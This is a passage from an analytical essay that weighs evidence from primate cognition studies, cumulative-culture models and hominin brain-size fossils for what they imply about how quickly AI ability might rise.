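Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do. The table shows the percentage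 of correct responses.

| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Cause and effect | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding goals and perceptions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. A uniform advantage in general intelligence would not produce this pattern.

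However, the averages depend heavily on a few trials. Learning from a demonstration accounts for about two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees, and each participant had only three trials of it. The equal scores for cause and effect depend on a single trial of using a stick to reach a reward, in which chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the other three causal tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, and not only in social skills.

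Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, so the tie was partly a result of the study's design. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. The study can show that social skills develop early in humans, but not that, without culture, an adult human's other abilities would be no better than a chimpanzee's.

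De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected in a published letter, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, that the apes had to learn from a different species. The children dealt with another human, had a parent beside them and received spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and had no instructions. In other experiments, apes had learned well from familiar apes and from people they had bonded with.

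Herrmann and colleagues answered that most of these differences would have affected the physical tasks too. They had also measured how participants reacted to unfamiliar people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. The one earlier study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. The researchers added that apes learn socially but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children tend to follow the exact method. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean chimpanzees can't learn by watching. Still, preferring their own methods would make it hard for apes to preserve a good technique for generations.

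Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, raise a broader objection. They argue that in nine studies comparing apes with children, including this one, the groups always differed in upbringing, testing conditions and selection of participants, and usually in age. Most of the apes had grown up without the daily pointing and showing that children experience. In one of the studies, two apes that people had raised from an early age understood pointing about as well as the children. Tomasello and Call (2008) defend such comparisons, arguing that captive apes have no fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. This doesn't address the objection about upbringing, since apes raised in human homes may do better than both.

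The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect a difference in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found the monkeys largely comparable to apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If apes are more intelligent than monkeys, equal scores on these tasks are weak evidence that children and chimpanzees have equal general ability. The large difference in copying is harder to dismiss, and it matters most for explaining culture.

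### How accurate copying leads to cumulative culture

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, modelled what happens when individuals copy each other more or less accurately. Small improvements in accuracy were enough to produce cumulative culture, even though the model assumes no major change in the brain. They found that modifying and combining ideas mattered less than accuracy, and that completely new inventions seemed unimportant.

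If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *f*, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *f*) transmissions, counting the one that fails. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the average from 10 transmissions to 20. Ngo mentioned this doubling in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* as a reason why culture might become useful abruptly.

A simple extension shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose each generation keeps a share *f* of the knowledge it inherits and adds one unit of new invention. In the last column, people also combine existing ideas, which adds knowledge equal to 6% of what they inherited.

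| Accuracy of copying | Average number of transmissions | Total knowledge with invention only | Total knowledge with invention and combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Levels off at 10 | Levels off at 25 |
| 95% | 20 | Levels off at 20 | Eventually grows by 1% per generation |
| 99% | 100 | Levels off at 100 | Eventually grows by 5% per generation |
| 100% | No limit | Grows by 1 unit per generation | Eventually grows by 6% per generation |

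If people gain an extra 6% from combining ideas, raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95% turns a fixed stock of knowledge into one that grows forever. A small change in the brain could therefore have very large effects without making anyone much better at solving problems alone. But cleverer people could cross the same threshold without copying more accurately, because at 90% accuracy growth also begins if the gain from combining ideas rises from 6% to 11%.

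It may be difficult for evolution to reach such a threshold. In simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions if accuracy was above 85% and individuals already learned mainly from each other. If they began by learning mostly alone, which is more plausible, the required accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The researchers say they deliberately made conditions hard for social learning, which may exaggerate the result. A species can also face a "fitness valley", in which relying a little more on others lowers fitness, even though relying on them much more would raise it. This would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare despite its large eventual benefits.

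### Culture in other animals

A strict zero-to-one difference requires other animals to have no cumulative culture. Few researchers now deny that they have culture of some kind. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that wild populations of all great apes differ in behaviour in ways that genes and surroundings don't fully explain, which suggests that they learn from each other. The dispute is now about how apes copy and whether human culture needs special forms of copying.

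Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn skills from others that they don't invent alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave sanctuary chimpanzees a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to open it, and 14 others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. Untrained bees didn't solve it in up to 24 days, but some learned how from trained bees.

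These results weaken the claim that only humans can learn skills beyond what they would invent for themselves. They don't show an animal tradition improving step by step, because in both cases people taught the first animals the solution.

Homing pigeons come closer to repeated improvement. When experienced birds fly with new ones and the pairs change over time, their routes become more direct. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this in a computer model of navigators that lack sophisticated communication or thought. But a route can't become shorter than a straight line, so the process soon reaches its limit, whereas human technology keeps creating new things to improve.

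Apes also seem to have more capacity for copying than they normally use. Kalan and Tennie note that researchers have trained captive apes to imitate, and that brain scans before and after training showed changes matching the improvement. Teaching is much rarer in apes than in humans, and *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes teach explicitly. The differences between ape and human culture may therefore have started as differences of degree. With a threshold like the one in the model, such differences would be enough to produce societies that look different in kind.

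### Large brains long before advanced technology

Advanced technology appeared long after large brains did, which suggests that large individual brains weren't enough to produce it. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. An online discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, dates farming to about 12,000 years ago, the first known city to about 9,000 and writing to about 5,000. By those dates, our species lived without farming for the first 96% of its history. Neanderthals had brains of similar size and never farmed.

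This is strong evidence that a large brain isn't sufficient. The case is even clearer for the last few centuries, since few people would credit the Industrial Revolution mainly to biological change. Yudkowsky mentions the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that natural selection had made British people more conscientious, but considers it a small qualification. He argues that the eleventh century differs from the twenty-first mainly because of a series of discoveries that had to come in order, as people had to discover electricity before they could invent the transistor.

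Another cause of the delay, according to Scalise Sugiyama (2024) in *Cumulative Culture*, is that for most of human history people had to keep knowledge in memory and pass it on by speech, which made it easy to lose. A summary of Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* in the online discussion describes isolated groups that became too small and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Climate and luck may also have delayed farming.

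But knowledge could have been growing throughout the long delay. If it grew by only 0.1% in each 25-year generation, after 300,000 years it would have grown about 160,000 times, and half of the total would have appeared in the last 17,000 years. Steady growth would look like a long wait followed by a sudden rise, even with no change in the brain. Steady growth can't explain the whole record, though, because at that rate the last 200 years would have added less than 1%. Growth must have sped up, probably as populations became larger and people kept better records.

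Early humans were already using their brains to live differently from apes. One participant in the discussion points out that anatomically modern humans depended on cooking, grinding and other learned ways of preparing food. The lag is good evidence that individual brains don't account for all of modern technology. It is weaker evidence about the difference between early humans and apes, because we can learn little from stone tools and ways of preparing food about how much each person could have worked out alone.

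### Why culture needs able individuals

Culture also depends on the people who learn, judge and improve it, since copying spreads an improvement only after somebody has found it. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) presents a model in which accurate copying evolves when learning takes little effort, traits are complex and individuals learn a lot on their own. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends as critically on flexible thinking as on accurate copying.

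However, people can sometimes improve things without understanding them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes laboratory experiments in which chains of volunteers pass on solutions or objects such as paper aeroplanes. Larger groups and accurate methods of passing on knowledge, such as teaching, made improvement more likely. But performance could also improve when participants did not understand why a solution worked, as long as they copied the more successful ones. This works best when people can easily see which version is better and each improvement is close to the last, so it is a less plausible explanation for the development of quantum mechanics.

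Culture may also have led to more able individuals. If animals can learn useful skills from others, selection may favour brains that learn well in general. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from two closely related species. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. This result fits the idea, though a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes. In hominins, this effect would have added to the self-reinforcing niche that Shulman describes.

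For this reason, it is hard to divide the human lead into a share for culture and a share for ability. Building a rocket takes both, since a human child with no culture would not build one, nor would a chimpanzee raised by engineers. In the model of copying above, at 95% accuracy, knowledge grows without limit if people gain 6% from combining ideas but levels off at 100 units if they gain only 4%. That small difference in ability accounts for all the later growth, even though almost everything people know comes from earlier generations.

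No study shows what share of the gap comes from individual ability. The evidence supports crediting culture with most of the difference between a hunter-gatherer and an astronaut, because their brains are so similar. Individual ability, including the ability to learn a language and copy accurately, probably accounts for much more of the difference between a chimpanzee and a hunter-gatherer. It also matters among people with access to the same books, only some of whom understand linear algebra. The Moon landing is therefore a poor measure of the returns on a better brain, but those returns could still be large.

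### What AI gains from exact copying

AI has already received much of what culture gave humans. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they can't repeat the human jump from almost no accumulated knowledge to a great deal of it. A participant in the online discussion imagines giving somebody in 1950 the computers and code to train a modern language model. Without the internet to learn from, the model might not have been able to do much.

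AI adds the ability to copy skills quickly and exactly. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while a computer can copy a trained model in minutes. The copy includes skills that people acquire only through long practice and can't easily teach.

In the model of copying, once people combine ideas, raising accuracy alone from 99% to 100% increases growth only from 5% to 6% per generation. Speed could matter far more, because a generation that takes a day instead of 25 years would allow about 9,000 times as many rounds of improvement in the same period. This holds only if discoveries arrive as quickly as copies. Pope expects AI systems to have difficulty extending their abilities to a new field without gathering data from it, just as human science stalls without experiments.

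The number of AI systems also matters. By the formula for one-time gains, a million systems that share everything would match 100 million people who share 1%, assuming that each system contributes as much as a person. Copies of a single model may contribute less, since they begin with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. They would have to work on different problems and then combine what they learned, which is harder than making an exact copy. If they managed it, all the systems would immediately have access to any further improvement in one system's ability.

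## The argument that gains were already getting harder

Culture has made people far more powerful in the last 10,000 years, but their brains have not grown in that time and may have shrunk. This is a problem for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of hominin brains that extra brain tissue was still adding ability and that extra ability was still adding fitness. By the same reasoning, if brains stopped growing, extra tissue may have begun to add less ability, or extra ability less fitness.

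Two more general arguments support the same conclusion. Nerve cells face physical limits that make larger brains less efficient, and many problems become exponentially harder with further progress. If all this is right, evolution had used up the easy improvements by the time of *Homo sapiens*, and AI developers may also run out of them near human level.

### The end of brain growth

Neanderthals had brains as large as those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, and larger than the average human brain today. The table gives figures from *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023).

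| Sample | Number measured | Mean volume |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals less than 115,000 years old | 14 | 1,459 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 to 11,700 years ago | 136 | 1,458 ml |
| Recent people from 122 populations | 5,288 | 1,349 ml |
| Recent people from East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Australia | 768 | 1,300 ml |

The averages depend on which fossils researchers include. Tattersall and colleagues give 1,415 ml for all Neanderthals but 1,567 ml for a group of ten, most of them later.

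Within our own species, brain volume shows no upward trend between 300,000 years ago and the end of the Ice Age, more than 11,000 generations. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds an increase from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, but that period includes growth from before *Homo sapiens*.

### Have brains shrunk?

Anthropologists have reported since the 1930s that brains became smaller after the Ice Age. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date the change. They collected 985 skulls from the last ten million years, 699 of them from the last 11,700, and looked for dates when the trend in brain volume changed. The most recent change was about 3,000 years ago. After that, their fitted line falls by about 11%, roughly 50 times as fast as the earlier growth.

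Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that only 23 of the skulls came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. Another 578, more than half, were in a single group dated to 100 years ago. They replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century and analysed the last 300,000 years, then the last 30,000. They found no change around 3,000 years ago and no overall trend. In Advanced Science News' *No, the human brain did not shrink*, Villmoare adds that he sees no reason for selection to reduce brain size, because human survival depends so heavily on solving complex problems.

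In their 2023 reply, DeSilva and colleagues removed 307 skulls of uncertain background and added others, including 15 from the thinly sampled period. They pointed out that averaging by century gives one skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from another. They also compared Ice Age skulls directly with three separate sets of modern data and found a fall of roughly 100 to 150 ml each time.

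The reply is convincing about the method. The last 3,000 years can supply at most 30 of the century averages, so the test could easily miss a recent fall. But the direct comparison is also weak, because modern populations differ in average brain size by tens of millilitres, and some of the apparent fall could come from comparing different populations. Studies within one region largely avoid this problem. One study of 718 male skulls from China found a fall of 7.2% since the Bronze Age, and another found that skulls became smaller over time in 17 of 20 populations.

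It therefore seems likely that brains shrank somewhat, but it is much less certain when. The anthropologist Maciej Henneberg, using about 14,000 skulls, also placed most of the decrease in the last 3,000 years. Smaller bodies explain only part of the decrease. People today weigh about 5 kg less than people did in the Ice Age, which would account for about 22 ml of it.

### Less ability or fewer offspring

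For takeoff, the long plateau matters more than the size of the later fall. Yudkowsky concedes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. He also concedes that either the ability gained from more brain tissue (the cognitive return) or the offspring gained from more ability (the fitness return) may have levelled off. He adds that a smaller brain need not be less intelligent, since its design may have become more efficient.

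Most explanations for the shrinkage concern fitness returns or efficiency. In 2021, DeSilva and colleagues suggested that people came to rely on stored knowledge and group decisions, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They compared this with ants, whose colonies solve problems that no single ant could. A person who can rely on other people's thinking gains less from being able to do it all alone. However, complex societies arose at very different times around the world, and the 2021 study did not organise its data to test whether brains shrank in each place when they did. A similar decrease in brain size among hunter-gatherers would also be hard to explain this way.

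Tattersall and colleagues propose that language allowed people to think in symbols, which produced better results with less brain tissue, and that brains shrank because thinking had improved. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because they date the change to roughly 100,000 years ago, yet their own figures show very large brains tens of thousands of years later.

The fall may not be genetic, since poorer nutrition in childhood can also reduce brain size. But selection could have produced it. A loss of 150 ml is about one standard deviation, which over 3,000 years, or 120 generations, is less than 0.01 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich puts the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15, so a small but consistent bias toward smaller brains would have been enough.

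A recent model shows that brains can stop growing even if extra tissue remains just as useful for thinking. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) simulates females who divide their energy between the brain, reproduction and the rest of the body. The brain learns skills that bring in more energy. An adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain, but each further increase in skill brings in less additional energy than the last.

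In the model, brains reach human size if individuals face 60% of their challenges alone, 30% in cooperation with others and 10% in competition between groups. If they face 80% alone and 20% in cooperation, brains reach Neanderthal size, which is slightly larger. Cooperation leads to smaller brains because individuals can use each other's skills. By the time simulated brains reach human size, a larger brain slightly reduces fitness overall.

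González-Forero and Gómez-Robles chose these percentages to reproduce the known brain and body sizes, so the match isn't evidence that early humans spent their time this way. But the model shows that a plateau can occur without any fall in cognitive returns.

The table shows how researchers could tell the possible causes of a plateau apart.

| Cause of the plateau | Does a larger brain still add much ability? | Does more ability still add offspring? | Implication for AI |
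|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive returns fell | No | Yes | Enlarging an existing design may help little |
| Fitness returns fell | Yes | No | None |
| Larger brains became too costly for the body | Yes | Yes, before counting the costs | None, unless machines face similar costs |

Measurements of living people can partly answer the first question. The correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ suggests that larger brains still bring some cognitive benefit. Comparing siblings would be a better test, because they usually share much of their upbringing and nutrition. But even a precise estimate for people today would not show whether the benefit was greater in *Homo erectus*.

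The second question is harder to answer from modern data, because contraception and medicine have changed the link between ability and number of children. Skulls from before and after the start of farming in many separate regions would help. If brains shrank each time people began living in larger societies, whatever the date, that would support the hypothesis that fitness returns fell. Breeding experiments can measure both returns in the same animals, as biologists have done with guppies, though guppies may be a poor guide to humans.

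AI offers a more direct test of cognitive returns than evolution does, because developers can enlarge a network and measure its ability, whereas evolution selects for reproductive success. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that larger networks have been central to recent progress in AI. That progress is better evidence about machines than human skull size is, though it doesn't prove that a larger human brain would have worked equally well.

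### Birth, food and childhood

A larger brain has to be born, fed and trained. Anthropologists disagree about what limits its size at birth. The traditional explanation is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, so a baby with a larger head might not fit through the birth canal. A newer explanation is that the mother's metabolism sets the limit. Late in pregnancy, the fetus needs energy almost as fast as she can supply it, and birth comes before it needs more than she can supply. The two limits may also work together, since a wider pelvis would not help a mother who could not feed a larger fetus.

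Most of the brain's growth happens after birth, so neither limit directly fixes the size of an adult's brain. But that growth takes food and time. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a newborn's brain uses about 65% of its body's resting energy. Recent scans suggest that human brains reach their full volume at about age 12, compared with two to five for chimpanzees. A larger brain might mean an even longer, and therefore riskier, childhood.

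Food limits adults as well. Other great apes use about 9% of their energy on their brains and have to look for food for up to eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel argues that humans can use 20% only because cooking lets them get more energy from the same food.

If limits like these held brains back, growth would depend on when the limits eased, and we could learn little from it about how hard it was to design a better brain. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) offers some support for this view. Hubbe and Harvati measured 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones, and compared the changes over time with six models of evolution. Random change or long stability fitted better than steady selection in one direction. They suggest that brains grew when hunting, cooking and other behaviour loosened earlier constraints. But they had to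 sort the fossils into a handful of groups, which they acknowledge may be too few to detect short bursts of selection.

Energy can't easily explain the whole plateau. *Shrunken Social Brains?* points out that we might expect farming and life in larger groups to have made brains grow, or at least stay the same size. Brains shrank instead. Farming may have produced more food but a poorer diet, or fitness returns may have fallen at the same time.

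None of these limits has to apply to a machine. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain that used ten times as much power would need about 3,700 more kilocalories a day, which is more than most people eat. Using 200 watts is ordinary for a computer, but AI developers face their own limits on electricity, chips and money.

### Physical limits on neurons

Even if food and the need to fit through the birth canal didn't limit brain size, a brain would become less efficient as it grew. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that "it is very likely that there is a law of diminishing returns" to adding more brain cells. One reason is that signals in a larger brain have to travel further along the axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%.

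The speed of a signal grows roughly with the square root of the axon's width. Suppose a brain doubles in volume and keeps the same shape. Distances grow by 26%, so signals must travel 26% faster to arrive as quickly as before, which requires long-distance axons to be 59% thicker. Each of these axons then uses twice as much energy and takes up more than three times as much space, even though the brain is only twice as large.

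In practice, larger brains have somewhat thicker axons, but signals still take longer to cross the brain. Each neuron also connects directly to a smaller share of the others, and the brain is divided into more specialised areas, which need fewer long-distance connections. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains. This may help explain why a cow, whose brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, doesn't seem any cleverer.

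Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but their thinner axons would produce more false signals. A neuron sends a signal by opening tiny protein gates called ion channels, which heat can also open by accident. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, because it has so many channels, but can set off a false signal in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit on how thin they can be.

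These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns from adding neurons to a brain, but weaker evidence that intelligence itself becomes much harder to improve at the human level. Long axons were already a problem for animals much less intelligent than people, and primates reduced the problem by keeping most of their neurons small. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit on what they can do. He expects further investment to become gradually less worthwhile, which leaves open how fast the returns fall.

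Brains may also have room to improve without more neurons. In brain-scan studies, people whose brain areas communicated more directly tended to have higher IQs and better working memory. These are correlations, and one study had just 29 participants. If more direct connections do improve thinking, the obstacle to having more of them is partly the space and energy they take up.

Computers use different materials from brains. Light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times as fast as a nerve signal, so a machine can be much larger than a brain before distance slows it down as much. Wiring is still a problem, because large AI systems have to move enormous amounts of data between chips. Very small transistors also become unreliable. But according to Scientific American, engineers can redesign a chip using new technology, while evolution has to build on what animals already have.

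### Exponential search

The most general argument for diminishing returns, which doesn't depend on biology, is that many problems require searching through possible solutions, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In a board game with 30 legal moves in each position, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work. With a thousand times the computing power, a program that checks every sequence of moves can therefore look only about two moves further.

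If AI research is like this, self-improvement would fizzle out in the way Yudkowsky describes. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself and gains the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.91, in units of ability. Adding those 6.91 units to the original work raises the total gain only to about 6.915, and repeating the process adds almost nothing. In 2013, Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended this view seriously and at length.

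The argument is weak where it infers a slow search from a huge number of possibilities. A gene with 1,000 letters has about 10^602 possible sequences, yet evolution produced useful genes after trying only a tiny fraction of them, because many small changes to a working gene leave it working and a few improve it. Better methods also reduce the work. Game programs can skip lines of play that could not affect their choice, which in the best case lets them look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. An AI that improves its own methods would likewise make the search easier, as well as adding effort to it.

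Returns that are logarithmic on one scale can also be roughly proportional on another. According to figures Vinding cites, chess computers gained roughly 2,600 rating points while their computing power grew a millionfold, or about 430 points for every tenfold increase. On the rating scale, that is a sharply diminishing return. But a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent, so the odds against a fixed opponent improved roughly in proportion to computing power. Better software produced some of the gain, so the return on hardware alone was lower.

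Hominin brains grew only fourfold, which counts against the steepest version of the argument. But that growth can't show whether AI research has logarithmic returns, because no hominin was trying to design a better brain. A takeoff depends on how much sooner a more able AI finds the next improvement, which neither chess ratings nor brain volumes measure.

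## Whether brain growth sped up: the fossil evidence

Yudkowsky thought that a chart of hominin brain size over time looked linear or curved slightly upward. If he was right, growth did not slow as brains approached their present size, apart from the recent shrinkage. Several groups have tested the shape of the curve statistically and reached different answers, in large part because they measured growth and grouped the fossils differently.

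### Millilitres or percentages

Suppose average brain size grows from 450 ml to 900 ml in a million years, and to 1,350 ml in the next million. Each step adds 450 ml, so growth looks steady on an ordinary chart. But the first step doubles brain size and the second increases it by only half, so proportional growth has slowed considerably. To keep up the earlier pace, brain size would have had to double again, to 1,800 ml.

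Steady proportional growth between the same endpoints would go from 450 ml to 779 ml at the halfway point and 1,350 ml at the end, an increase of 73% in each half. In millilitres, this looks like acceleration, because the first increase is 329 ml and the second is 571 ml. Whether people see acceleration in the chart therefore depends on the volume at the halfway point.

| Volume halfway in time between 450 and 1,350 ml | Growth in millilitres | Growth in percentages |
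|---|---|---|
| Below 779 ml | Speeds up | Speeds up |
| Between 779 and 900 ml | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Above 900 ml | Slows down | Slows down |

Most researchers plot the logarithm of brain volume, so that equal percentage increases take up equal distances on the chart. Du, Zipkin and colleagues justified this in their 2018 paper, *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, by saying that a doubling from 400 to 800 ml means more biologically than an increase from 1,000 to 1,400 ml. The convention is reasonable for anatomy, but nobody has shown that intelligence follows the same scale.

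Whether growth is measured in percentages or in millilitres makes a large difference over the whole record. Gingerich fits a straight line to the logarithms of brain volume, which implies growth of about 52% per million years. In millilitres, the same line adds about 210 ml between three and two million years ago, and 480 ml in the last million years. Yudkowsky's chart seemed to show growth that was at least linear in millilitres. If it was only linear, growth would have been slowing in percentage terms.

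### Steady growth or bursts

Du and colleagues grouped skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago into 200,000-year intervals. They compared six descriptions of the trend, including random change, long stability, and stability followed by gradual growth. Steady proportional growth fitted best by a wide margin, and changing the length of the intervals did not affect the result. However, none of the six allowed for growth that gradually speeds up. The data also end before brains reached their largest size.

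Gingerich combined data from 14 earlier studies into a set of 233 skulls extending almost to the present, and grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals. In the grouped data, brain size grew during two periods, each after a long period with little change.

| Period | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago | Roughly stable |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | Increasing |
| 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago | Roughly stable |
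| 700,000 to 10,000 years ago | Increasing |

Diniz-Filho and colleagues (2019) note that older studies had also found some stability in relative brain size between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago. During this pause, suitable mutations may have been rare, or a larger brain may not have been worth the energy. Growth resumed when brains were already about twice the size of an australopith's, so whatever had held them back was not permanent.

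These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the pattern depends on the length of the intervals. With intervals of 50,000 years, Gingerich's periods of growth can't be told apart from random change. With intervals of 200,000 years, the periods of growth have a clear direction and the stable periods look random. A single line through all the skulls shows only a steady rise.

Dating errors limit how short an interval can be used to measure brain growth. The typical error is 5% to 8% of a fossil's age, or about 100,000 years for a skull from the middle of the record. If brains had grown by 200 ml in 20,000 years, these errors could spread the growth over 200,000 years and make it look a tenth as fast. Many short bursts could therefore look like one gradual trend.

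Gingerich estimates that the typical change from one generation to the next was 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as biologists find in living animals. If every generation had changed by that much in the same direction, the whole increase since 3.2 million years ago, about 13 standard deviations, would have taken fewer than 90 generations. It took about 127,600, an average of 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, so nearly all the short-term changes must have cancelled out.

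The estimate of 0.15 is less secure than the long-term average, because no one has measured fossil brains one generation apart. Grouping the skulls into 100,000-year intervals lowers it to 0.009. The ungrouped figure is probably too high, since some of the differences between skulls reflect variation between individuals.

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026) point out in *Through Time and Across Traits* that a weak but persistent bias towards larger brains could explain both the long trend and the pauses. Suppose that brain size rises by an average of one unit per interval, with a standard deviation of three units. Brains would shrink in about 37% of the intervals, yet after 100 intervals they would almost certainly be larger. Occasional reversals are therefore compatible with a long-term trend, and a smooth trend doesn't imply that selection was constant.

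The length of the trend is unusual. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements, only 5% of which were best explained by change in a consistent direction. More sensitive methods raised this to 13%. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest that a trend can last this long if adapting to a problem makes the problem bigger. In their theory, hominins hunted large animals until few were left, and then needed more skill to catch smaller ones. If something like this happened, continued growth might reflect an increasingly demanding way of life rather than easier improvements to the brain.

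### Growth relative to the body

The best-known evidence for acceleration comes from brain size relative to body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) used data on other primates to predict each hominin's brain size from its body size. For *Homo sapiens*, the prediction was 438 ml, while the average in the paper's fossil sample was 1,478 ml. The paper then examined how the excess over the prediction changed in nine kinds of hominin, allowing for how closely they were related.

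They compared four descriptions using AICc, a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for more complexity, so lower is better. The last column shows each description's relative support, calculated from the differences between scores.

| Description of the change | AICc | Support relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Random change at a constant pace | −14.58 | 1% |
| Upward trend at a constant pace | −17.56 | 5% |
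| Change at an increasing pace, in no set direction | −21.93 | 48% |
| Upward trend at an increasing pace | −23.38 | 100% |

The two descriptions in which change sped up did much better than the others. The best description beat the next best by 1.45, a small difference. The study is therefore stronger evidence that change sped up than that it had a consistent direction.

The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Miller and colleagues measure it with δ (delta), which is above 1 if change sped up, and estimate it at 8.36. Taken literally, this means expected variation in relative brain size grew with the 8.36th power of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Nearly 60% of this variation would have built up in the last tenth of that time, or about 740,000 years. Nine data points can't establish such a precise pattern, especially as the two most extreme belong to *Homo sapiens* and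 Neanderthals, which shared most of their evolutionary history.

The acceleration also depends heavily on the correction for body size. The next table uses the volumes and predictions that Miller and colleagues report.

| Step | Increase in brain volume | Increase relative to the volume expected for the body |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo habilis* | 33% | 25% |
| *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus* | 59% | 11% |
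| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 53% | 53% |

*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) lists average dates for these species that put about 1.4 million years between the first two and 0.9 million years between each later pair. Raw brain volume therefore grew slightly more slowly from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. After the correction for body size, it grew several times as fast. *Homo habilis* females weighed an estimated 32 kg and *Homo erectus* females 57 kg, so most of the brain growth between them looks like part of a general increase in size. *Homo sapiens* females in the sample weighed the same as *Homo erectus* females, so the correction removes none of the later growth.

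The weight for *Homo habilis* comes from just two individuals. If the true average was 40 kg, the first two increases in the last column would change from 25% and 11% to roughly 9% and 28%. The third increase would still be the largest, but the second would be larger than the first instead of smaller.

How to correct for body size is also open to dispute. Researchers usually assume that brain size and body size follow a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found a curve instead, using data on 4,679 species from seven classes of animals. Brain size rises less steeply with body size in larger animals, so a straight line can mispredict brain size in very small or very large species.

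Researchers also disagree about when hominin brains became unusually large for their bodies. Miller and colleagues found that all nine kinds of hominin they studied, including australopiths, had brains at least 50% larger than predicted. But Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, places australopiths on the ordinary primate line relating brain size to body size, with hominins departing from it later. If an analysis starts with an ordinary ape-sized brain, more of the growth falls in the later period, so acceleration is easier to find.

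### Growth within species or between them

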